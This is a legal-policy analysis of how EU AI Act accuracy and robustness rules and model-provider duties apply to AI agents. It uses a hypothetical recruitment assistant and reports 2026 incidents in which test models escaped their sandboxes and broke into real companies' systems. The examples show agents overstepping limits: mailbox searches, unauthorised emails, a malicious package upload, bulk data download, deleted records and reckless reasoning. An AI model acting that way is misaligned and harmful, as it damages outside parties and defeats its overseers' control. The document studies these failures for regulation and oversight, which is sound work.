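Separate tests answer much of the objection, though they cannot supply a correct answer where none exists. In the housing example, a tester could check whether the agent applied the income limit correctly, but not whether it balanced efficiency and equity correctly. Recruitment falls between these two cases. The figure of 100 suitable applicants is an assumption, since two experienced recruiters may disagree about who is suitable. The employer could wait to see how people perform in the job, but would learn this only about those it hired.

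These difficulties also affect conventional recruitment software. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a German-language legal commentary that makes a similar criticism of the accuracy requirement for AI systems in general. An open-ended agent raises other difficulties. Its seller needs a test for every high-risk use within its intended purpose, and if that purpose is "any task", the list could be long. Each employer also describes the job in its own words, so a good recruitment test must vary the instructions as well as the CVs. Finally, an agent takes many steps to produce a shortlist, and any of them might cause harm even if the shortlist is good.

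A measure of accuracy can take account of those steps. In a non-binding guide to robustness, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), treats reachability as accuracy over several steps. Reachability concerns whether an agent reaches the states that count as success and avoids those that count as failure. Suppose the assistant produces an acceptable shortlist in 90 out of 100 test runs, but in 6 of those 90 it also emails rejections without permission. Its score is 90% if the tester checks only the shortlists, but 84% if the tester also counts unauthorised emails as failures. Counting such failures makes accuracy a more useful measure for agents, provided that someone has listed them beforehand.

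### Whether robustness fits better

Gardhouse and colleagues prefer robustness because agents often fail over time and through contact with users, other systems or their surroundings. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins at consumers' expense. They think paragraph 4 could require agents to withstand failures that arise among several agents, because it mentions interaction with other systems.

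A tester can sometimes check robustness without knowing the right answer. AESIA gives the example of software that detects false reports. The tester randomly changes 5% of the words in a report and checks whether the classification stays the same. The seller could similarly change a CV's layout or a few unimportant words and check whether the ranking changes. AESIA cautions that such a test guarantees nothing about documents outside the sample.

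However, stability is valuable only if the original performance was good. The assistant that rejects everyone passes every such test, because no change to a CV alters its decision. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains why robustness cannot replace accuracy. A tester must specify what should stay the same and under which changes, and must also establish how well the system performs under normal conditions before deciding how large a decline to tolerate. All of this depends on the use, the data and the type of model.

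The choice of metric matters for robustness as well as accuracy. Researchers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy before and after a change, so the same system may look robust by one metric and fragile by another, as Nolte and colleagues point out. Suppose that unusual CV layouts cause the generous assistant to miss 20 more suitable applicants but change nothing else. Its accuracy falls only from 91% to 89%, while its recall falls from 80% to 60%. Robustness tests can reveal failures that an ordinary accuracy test would miss, but a provider still needs a baseline, which is hard to establish for many agent tasks.

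### Whether unintended means count as an error

Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise how the Act frames robustness. In their view, it deals mainly with technical faults and relies on remedies such as backup systems, blocks on low-confidence outputs and automatic shutdowns. It largely doesn't cover cases where an agent's objectives change or it pursues its goal in a way nobody intended.

Suppose the employer asks for applicants likely to stay at least two years. The assistant searches the company mailbox and finds an old message in which a colleague mentions that one applicant hopes to have children soon, so it ranks her lower. No component has broken and no one has attacked the system. The assistant's prediction that she will leave sooner might be correct, so an accuracy test based on how long people stay could reward the behaviour.

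Whether this violates the robustness rule depends on the meaning of "errors". The main support for a broad reading is Recital 75. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* page, high-risk systems should be resilient against "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that may result from their limitations or their environment. The examples include unexpected situations as well as errors and faults, and the suggested remedies include a safe stop when a system operates outside "predetermined boundaries". The backup plans in Article 15 are also only one possible way to achieve robustness. Nolte and colleagues add some historical support. They regard the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines as the conceptual basis of the Act, and those guidelines describe technical robustness as reliably behaving as intended.

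There are also good arguments for a narrow reading. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot create a duty the article lacks. Recital 75 also presents errors as a cause of undesirable behaviour, which suggests that not all undesirable behaviour is an error. Schnitzer and colleagues found that none of the requirements they classified as AI-specific explicitly addresses emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that developers did not design and may not expect. This finding is weaker evidence of what the law means than of how it is worded, because the four people who classified the requirements were AI engineers and researchers from one institution, and they agreed least about which requirements concerned AI-specific risks.

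The broad reading seems strongest when the agent crosses a boundary the provider has set. If the provider specifies that the agent must rank applicants using only the application files, searching the mailbox is an error in a fairly ordinary sense, and a tester can count how often it happens. Without such a boundary, a court would have to decide what the agent should have done, with little guidance from the word "errors". Relying on Article 15 alone could therefore reward providers for specifying as little as possible.

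Article 9 limits that incentive because it covers risks whether or not they arise from errors. Penalising an applicant because she may have children threatens her right to equal treatment. A seller that gives an agent access to a mailbox can foresee that the agent may find private information there. The seller would have to address the risk, perhaps by disabling mailbox searches during recruitment. Annex IV would also require the seller to document foreseeable unintended outcomes.

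Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 9 only a partial remedy. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it may miss harm that no provider anticipated and that emerges only in real use. This limitation hardly matters for the mailbox, which the seller can disconnect, but it matters more for problems that develop over months of use or from contact with other companies' agents. However, the provider must continue the Article 9 process after sale and take account of what it learns from monitoring, so a failure that was unforeseeable at launch becomes a known risk once customers have reported it.

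The assistant's performance also depends heavily on the employer, which decides what the assistant can access. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the Act requires relatively little of deployers such as the employer. In their view, deployers' only duties relevant to performance are logging and monitoring. The seller can partly make up for this through the instructions for use, which deployers must follow, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. If the instructions require employers to disconnect the mailbox before screening applicants, an employer that leaves it connected breaches its own duty under the Act.

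## The European standards meant to define accuracy and robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figures. EU product law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission has asked for AI Act standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. Work on these two is well behind the rest.

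### From request to citation

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies, which may refuse it. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries.
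2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021, and national standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the Act and comment on drafts, but do not vote or write the text.
3. The draft, now labelled "prEN", goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment. The committee works through the comments and prepares a final version, which becomes a European standard ("EN") once the members approve it.
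4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. For AI, it has chosen to use its own staff instead of outside consultants.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a cited standard covered accuracy and the seller of the office assistant followed it, authorities would have to treat the assistant as accurate enough unless someone showed otherwise. Standards are voluntary, so the seller could use another method, but it would have to justify that method. The presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers, which the standard must list in an annex. Following a standard on logging, for example, creates no presumption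 about accuracy.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), a dispute over stone supplied to an Irish builder, the EU Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, although a private body had written it. The Court can therefore interpret such standards much as it interprets legislation. The ruling also requires the European Commission to subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and to confirm that the final text complies with the law before citing it. According to the Commission, a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. Before then, the seller of an AI system can use a draft as a guide to good practice but cannot rely on it for a presumption of conformity.

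### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) set a deadline of 31 January 2025 for all ten areas. A formal request followed in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), gave them until 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after its adoption, but they missed that deadline too.

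The request defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task its provider designed it for, and treats "statistical accuracy" as only one of several metrics. A standard can therefore measure accuracy by counting completed tasks or broken rules, as well as correct predictions. However, the definition leaves at least two things open.

One open question is what "the task" means for a product sold for many tasks. The standardisation request refers to a single task and does not mention agents. It neither requires nor rules out a separate test for each high-risk use.

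A standard would also have to define how reliably a system must perform a task to count as capable of it. Suppose the assistant produces an acceptable shortlist in 70% of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one acceptable shortlist in three attempts is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The chance that all three are acceptable is 0.7³, or about 34%. A seller could cite the 97% as evidence of capability, but an employer that runs the assistant once for each vacancy has a 70% chance of an acceptable shortlist for any one vacancy, and a 34% chance of acceptable shortlists for all of three vacancies. Article 15 requires consistent performance, which favours measuring reliability, but a standard would still have to specify how many runs to test and how to count them.

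The request mostly leaves the choice of metrics and levels to providers. The standards must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate both, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standards themselves must set metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". For robustness, the request requires the drafters to cover every element of Article 15(4), but it does not define robustness or require a particular metric for it.

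A general clause also requires standards to reflect the state of the art, meaning accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. This could be a problem for agents, because methods for testing them are new and change quickly. A cautious committee might leave out the most relevant tests because too few people have adopted them.

### Where accuracy and robustness now sit

JTC 21 originally planned to cover both subjects in one document, prEN 18229-2, the second part of an "AI trustworthiness framework". Work on the document began in May 2025, according to the German standards body's register (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). A comment period on the combined draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian register (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*).

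The committee then rearranged the series. Part 1 had covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but now covers only logging. In March 2026, ISS listed a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. The committee later separated the two subjects, and the *AI trustworthiness framework* page on StandICT.eu, a site for standards experts, now gives Part 2 the title "Transparency". DIN's current entry for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a document about transparency. Anyone who looks up the accuracy standard by its old number will therefore find the transparency document.

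Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness Part 5, according to separate DIN entries. Both projects began on 4 August 2026. The table shows where the main documents stood in early December.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | At enquiry since May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
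| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry closed in October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026; no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026; no draft listed |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft for enquiry issued in May 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |

Cybersecurity, the third subject of Article 15, has its own draft, prEN 18282.

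The committee can reuse the combined draft and the comments on it, so the new start dates do not necessarily mean it is starting from nothing. But the registers give no reason for the split, and the work has been short of specialists. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated call for volunteers from StandICT.eu, says the organisers were "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects.

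Parts 4 and 5 may not be ready when the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. *prEN 18229-1*, a page on the logging draft from the standards seller iTeh Standards, implies about a year between the start of enquiry and publication. The quality-management standard entered enquiry in October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and was cited about a year later. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would need to enter enquiry almost immediately to be ready in time. JTC 21 has tried to speed up, and the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

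Little public text yet shows what the accuracy standard will require. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as containing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". This description gives no metrics or thresholds and does not mention general-purpose systems. According to DIN, the abstract of the earlier combined draft mentioned a method for adapting general requirements to particular "domains or applications". The new description omits that method, though the standard may still include it.

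The logging draft gives a small indication of how the series might treat agents. It lists changes in a system's accuracy among the events that logs can record. It also describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's actions from its logs to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. For the office assistant, that could mean recording each search, message and tool request. But if the seller's stated purpose is "any task", almost no action falls outside it, and the log alone cannot show whether the assistant did more than it should have.

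### What the quality and risk standards require

EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to make sure its systems comply with the law. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), may differ from the final standard. The draft requires the provider to turn its legal duties into specific requirements for each system, including accuracy and robustness requirements suited to the intended purpose. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, testable and consistent with one another.

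The provider must then write test plans that cover the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. A plan must set "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and the tests must be reproducible. The draft does not supply the limits. It refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which has since become the transparency standard, for more on testing accuracy.

Some of the procedures suit agents well. A provider must be able to identify each version of its system, and should link that version to the AI models inside it. It must also review the consequences of planned and unintended changes. A seller that replaces the assistant's underlying model could not simply keep using last year's test report. The requirement for completeness is harder to meet, because nobody can write a complete list of requirements for "any task". Sellers may respond by describing their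 agents' purposes more narrowly.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft standard prEN 18228, sets out how a provider should run the risk management process that Article 9 requires. It covers foreseeable misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems, which matters for an agent that exchanges messages with other companies' agents. The draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

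### Whether a good process can replace a performance level

One seller of recruitment assistants might require its product to find at least 85% of suitable applicants, while another requires only 50%. If both write the limit down beforehand, run reproducible tests, pass them and keep the results, both could satisfy the testing clause of the quality-management draft, even though the first assistant might miss 15 of every 100 suitable applicants and the second 50.

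The risk-management draft makes the lower limit harder to defend. The second seller would need to use objective criteria to explain why wrongly rejecting half of the suitable applicants is an acceptable risk to their rights. An authority could reject those criteria as unreasonable, but it would be relying on its own judgement because the draft contains no figure to compare them with.

There are good reasons to avoid fixed figures. A single minimum would make little sense across recruitment, border control and exam marking, and a figure a committee agreed in 2024 might already be far too low for the agents of 2026. A provider that sets its own limits can raise them as the technology improves and set different limits for different tasks, which an open-ended agent needs. A documented process can also catch problems that a score misses, such as an untested change in the assistant's memory.

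However, Article 15 requires the system itself to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and a provider could follow every procedure and still sell a poor product. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards also supports firmer requirements. According to the Commission, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. EN 18286 focuses on the company because it supports the Act's separate duty to run a quality management system, but that reason would not apply to an accuracy standard.

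The Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards against this checklist in February 2025. Its main concerns included how detailed the technical requirements were, though its reply to the Ombudsman does not give findings for each draft. It also decided that providers could not use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, to meet the quality-management duty, because that standard and the Act treat risk differently and have different overall aims.

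An accuracy standard could prescribe how accuracy is measured without prescribing the result. For recruitment, it could require every seller to report recall for specific groups, run each test several times, vary the employer's instructions and count unauthorised actions as failures. Sellers could still choose different limits, but employers and authorities could compare their products. A seller that settled for 50% would have to publish a figure visibly worse than its competitor's. This seems the most useful thing Part 4 could do for agents, although it would not settle how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many.

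Until the Commission cites such a standard, the provider must show for itself that its system complies. The quality-management draft allows a provider to use other standards or its own technical solutions if it documents them and justifies them with objective evidence. Article 41 also lets the Commission write "common specifications" to replace a missing or inadequate standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Spain's AESIA has already issued its robustness guide for use in the meantime. The guide cites prEN 18229-2 as a key technical reference, so it will need correcting now that robustness has moved to Part 5.

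### Standards in layers

Because the right robustness tests vary with the context, Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered standardisation framework that would adapt general requirements to particular contexts. The planned standards mostly apply to all high-risk systems at once, so they do not give providers the range of technical options that the Commission's request calls for.

For the office assistant, a general layer could define robustness and require the seller to state which behaviour should stay stable and under which changes. A recruitment layer could list relevant changes, such as scrambled CVs, unusual job titles and applications in several languages. A third layer, for agents that use language models, could add hidden instructions, failed tool requests and contradictory messages from users. The seller would combine the layers that applied to its product, so it would not have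 to invent every test itself.

Layered standards suit an open-ended agent better than a single general standard, because the committee could write a layer for each important high-risk use and apply it to both specialist software and general agents. The request allows specifications for particular sectors and purposes, and for accuracy it requires specific metrics where they are justified.

The difficulty is that a committee that has struggled to complete one general standard would have to write several more and keep them up to date. Separate layers could also miss failures that arise when an agent combines tasks, as when it reads a private email while scheduling meetings and later uses that email to rank an applicant. The committee would have to anticipate such cases and cover them in the layer for agents.

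### Who decides how much error is acceptable

A more detailed standard would help sellers, but it would also leave difficult choices to JTC 21. If the committee required a minimum precision for recruitment software but no minimum recall, it would be putting employers' interests before applicants', and technical expertise alone is not enough to make that choice. Critics object to private standards bodies making rules that affect fundamental rights without the openness expected of lawmakers.

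Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about the drafting of the AI standards. According to the European Commission's summary of the complaint, the group argued that a few large companies dominate the process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It said the drafting should follow the principles of openness and accountability because cited standards become part of EU law.

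The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry with a letter that put questions to the European Commission and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied that work on the standards needs technical and industry expertise, and that private companies are the standards' main users. It cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also noted that organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions take part with EU funding. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality standards.

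This evidence weakens the claim that industry controls the committee, but does not refute it. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the experts represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them. An "independent" expert in the survey could be a consultant to technology companies. The committee's overall balance also reveals little about who writes a particular clause on accuracy.

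Public access to the documents depends on the standard's stage of development. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission considers that this interest does not extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because none has legal effect before citation. It argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. People can still comment during public enquiry, but by then the committee has made many of its main choices.

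The Commission can only partly make up for this. It can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act, but it says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Since the Act gives no figure for accuracy, several different thresholds might meet those requirements. If thresholds were left to providers, each provider would make the value judgement itself, with even less public scrutiny than JTC 21 receives. Elected lawmakers could set minimum levels for the most sensitive uses, but they chose general wording partly because they could not foresee every system.

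The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, she announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness in the drafting (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding. But the accuracy and robustness projects are only four months old, so greater openness could still let job applicants' representatives see and challenge the choice of metrics before the committee settles it.

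## Agents that entered real systems during tests, and the duties of model providers

Work on the EU's accuracy standard has barely begun, but the AI Act already places duties on the companies that develop the models inside agents. Those with the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, whatever task a user later sets. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it an early test case in July, when both disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests.

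### What happened in the tests

An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Days later, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents involving its Claude models, and it has since found a fourth. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

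Anthropic describes its incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside firm had built, had left the connection open. The instructions did not say which systems Claude could attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

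The models reacted differently. Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed the package, and the model then entered a real security company's database. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real and decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it eventually realised its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

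In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it attacked was simulated. It revised this view in September and now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the models from different points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

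Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to conceal evidence or had a goal beyond the exercise. It has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff for a separate investigation.

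### Robustness failure, faulty test or correct performance?

Article 15 does not govern these incidents, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet and breaking into a practice target is not one of the uses in Annex III. The incidents are still a good test of the concept of robustness, since Article 15 requires resilience to errors in a system's environment and this environment contained an obvious error.

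The main reason to call this a robustness failure is that Claude had the information it needed to notice the error. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier record, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore understand the evidence, but in the middle of a long task it explained that evidence away.

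However, partially correcting the false description made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour, which suggests that the description did not cause it. Opus 4.7 fits the concept even less well. It correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

A developer could blame the test instead. A security consultant whose client gives her the wrong address does not deserve all the blame for entering a stranger's system. Anthropic's instructions contained a false statement and set no limits on targets, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The company believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

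This explains how the models reached real systems but not what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Customers' computer systems also contain wrong settings and outdated instructions. Many such errors are somebody's mistake, so a duty to withstand errors in the environment would cover very little if somebody else's mistake always excused the agent.

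The task was to attack a fictional target, so an agent that attacks a real company has chosen the wrong target, just as an office assistant that writes to the wrong applicant has made an error even if the letter is excellent. The statement that there was no internet access also implied a limit, though nobody had written it as one. One could still argue that the models performed correctly, because the exercise was open-ended and prescribed no method, as Anthropic explained in July. Some of the models stopped or tried to stop, but none pursued any other goal. A tester who defined accuracy as the share of hidden items retrieved would deduct nothing for a break-in, even though the agent had attacked the wrong target.

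The test was faulty, and the models failed too. It seems fair to call the failures of Mythos 5 and the research model failures of robustness, if robustness includes how a model reasons about its surroundings as well as whether its components keep working. Opus 4.7's failure concerned authorisation. A rule like Article 15 would cover that failure more easily if the provider had specified which systems were off limits.

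An office agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose an employer tells the agent that it is practising on a copy of the recruitment mailbox, but has connected it to the real one. The agent sends practice rejections, and real applicants begin to reply. A robust agent would stop and ask what was going on. The seller could test for this by giving the agent a false description of its surroundings and recording how much contrary evidence it needs before it stops.

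### Duties that apply whatever the task

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Article 55 covers models with systemic risk. Under the Act's definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It also has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

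RGPD's *Article 55* page, on a data protection site, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
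- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 requires no particular level of accuracy, so a model that often gave wrong answers could comply, and a very accurate one could fail to comply because its abilities made it dangerous. The four duties also do not refer to an intended purpose, so they are no harder to apply to a model that people can use for any task.

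Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models more widely. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must document how they trained and tested the model, including the results of their evaluations, and give the documentation to the authorities on request. Subject to the protection of trade secrets, they must also give companies that intend to build the model into an AI system enough information to have a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

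Article 53 may help the seller of the office assistant more than Article 55 does. If the seller bought its model from another company, it needs to know how the model behaves before it can show that the assistant is accurate and robust enough for recruitment. Article 53 seems to require the model's provider to disclose limitations such as a tendency to dismiss signs that the model's surroundings are real. This duty to disclose has no exception for a company that rules out high-risk uses, unlike the seller's own duty to help a customer that repurposes the assistant.

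But Article 53 covers companies that intend to integrate a model into a system. An employer that becomes a provider by turning the finished assistant into a recruitment tool has not integrated a model, so it may have no right to the information.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The main guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose working groups Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page.

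A company that signs the Code must write a framework explaining how it manages systemic risks and what level of risk it will accept. It must then identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

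The incidents only partly fit this list. The models carried out cyberattacks, but no malicious user had asked them to attack those organisations. They also did not resist a shutdown, although their developers had clearly failed to direct them reliably. The European Commission uses the broader label "incidents of loss of control", and on 9 October 2026 it convened a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel to discuss them.

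Some of the Code's testing requirements suit agents well. Testers must try to bring out a model's full abilities and must guard against the model deceiving them. They must also match their tests to how the provider expects people to use the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This can mean giving the model tools and the software that turns it into an agent. A test that only has the model answer questions might show little about what it would do with access to a mailbox and a terminal.

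METR's (2025) framework document, which is based on the Code, includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour. Such testing matters for agents because a fixed list of tests covers only the failures somebody has already thought of. The document also includes safety margins in case tests understate a risk. For example, a provider that considered it unacceptable for a model to leave its authorised systems in 1% of runs might add safeguards once the rate reached 0.2%.

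The provider must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the access they should have, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The provider does not need outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts.

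The Code might not have prevented the incidents. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. Open-ended testing might have revealed the problem, but only if a tester had happened to create similar conditions.

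The Code's rules on learning from failure seem more promising. When a provider identifies risks, it must take account of serious incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models. If an incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, the provider must review its whole framework without waiting for the annual review. Anthropic's published findings are therefore relevant to every signatory with a similar model, even if it has had no incident itself.

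Anthropic has since recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This improvement alone is not enough under the Code, which requires the provider to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The 30% figure is also hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

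### What the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Foo (2026). OpenAI also filed a serious-incident report, though Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required one. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law, and a quickly contained break-in may cause none of these.

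The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the AI Office's requests without naming the companies. She said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

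In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised further questions from the Commission to the two companies. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the reported questions concerns how often the models complete their tasks correctly.

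Both companies have replied. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

### Whether the Act covers a test that escapes

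The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, because it excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exclusion puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The argument is strongest for Anthropic's internal research model.

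The argument that a test is exempt is weaker for a model that the company also sells. Once such a model is on the market, its provider must assess the risks it poses, and a break-in during an earlier test is evidence of those risks even if the test was exempt. Article 55 also expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the rules can cover a model that a company uses only internally, for example if that use affects the rights of people in the EU. An agent that downloads Europeans' personal data might meet that condition.

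The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic could reply that it intended to test in a simulation, and that the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial with a particular aim. The Act's wording supports this reply, but accepting it would lead to an odd result, because a company that accidentally connected its test to the internet would be better protected than one that did so openly and with precautions.

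### What this approach adds, and where it stops

Article 55 concerns the serious harm a model could cause and whether its provider has done enough to prevent it. This approach often suits open-ended agents better than an accuracy duty, which concerns how often an agent does what its task requires. The provider can investigate whether a model ignores limits or attacks outsiders without first listing every job a customer might give it. A break-in also counts against the model whether or not it achieved the user's goal. The Code requires a new review when a model's propensities change materially, so providers must consider a model's capabilities and also its tendencies, which alignment evaluations measure.

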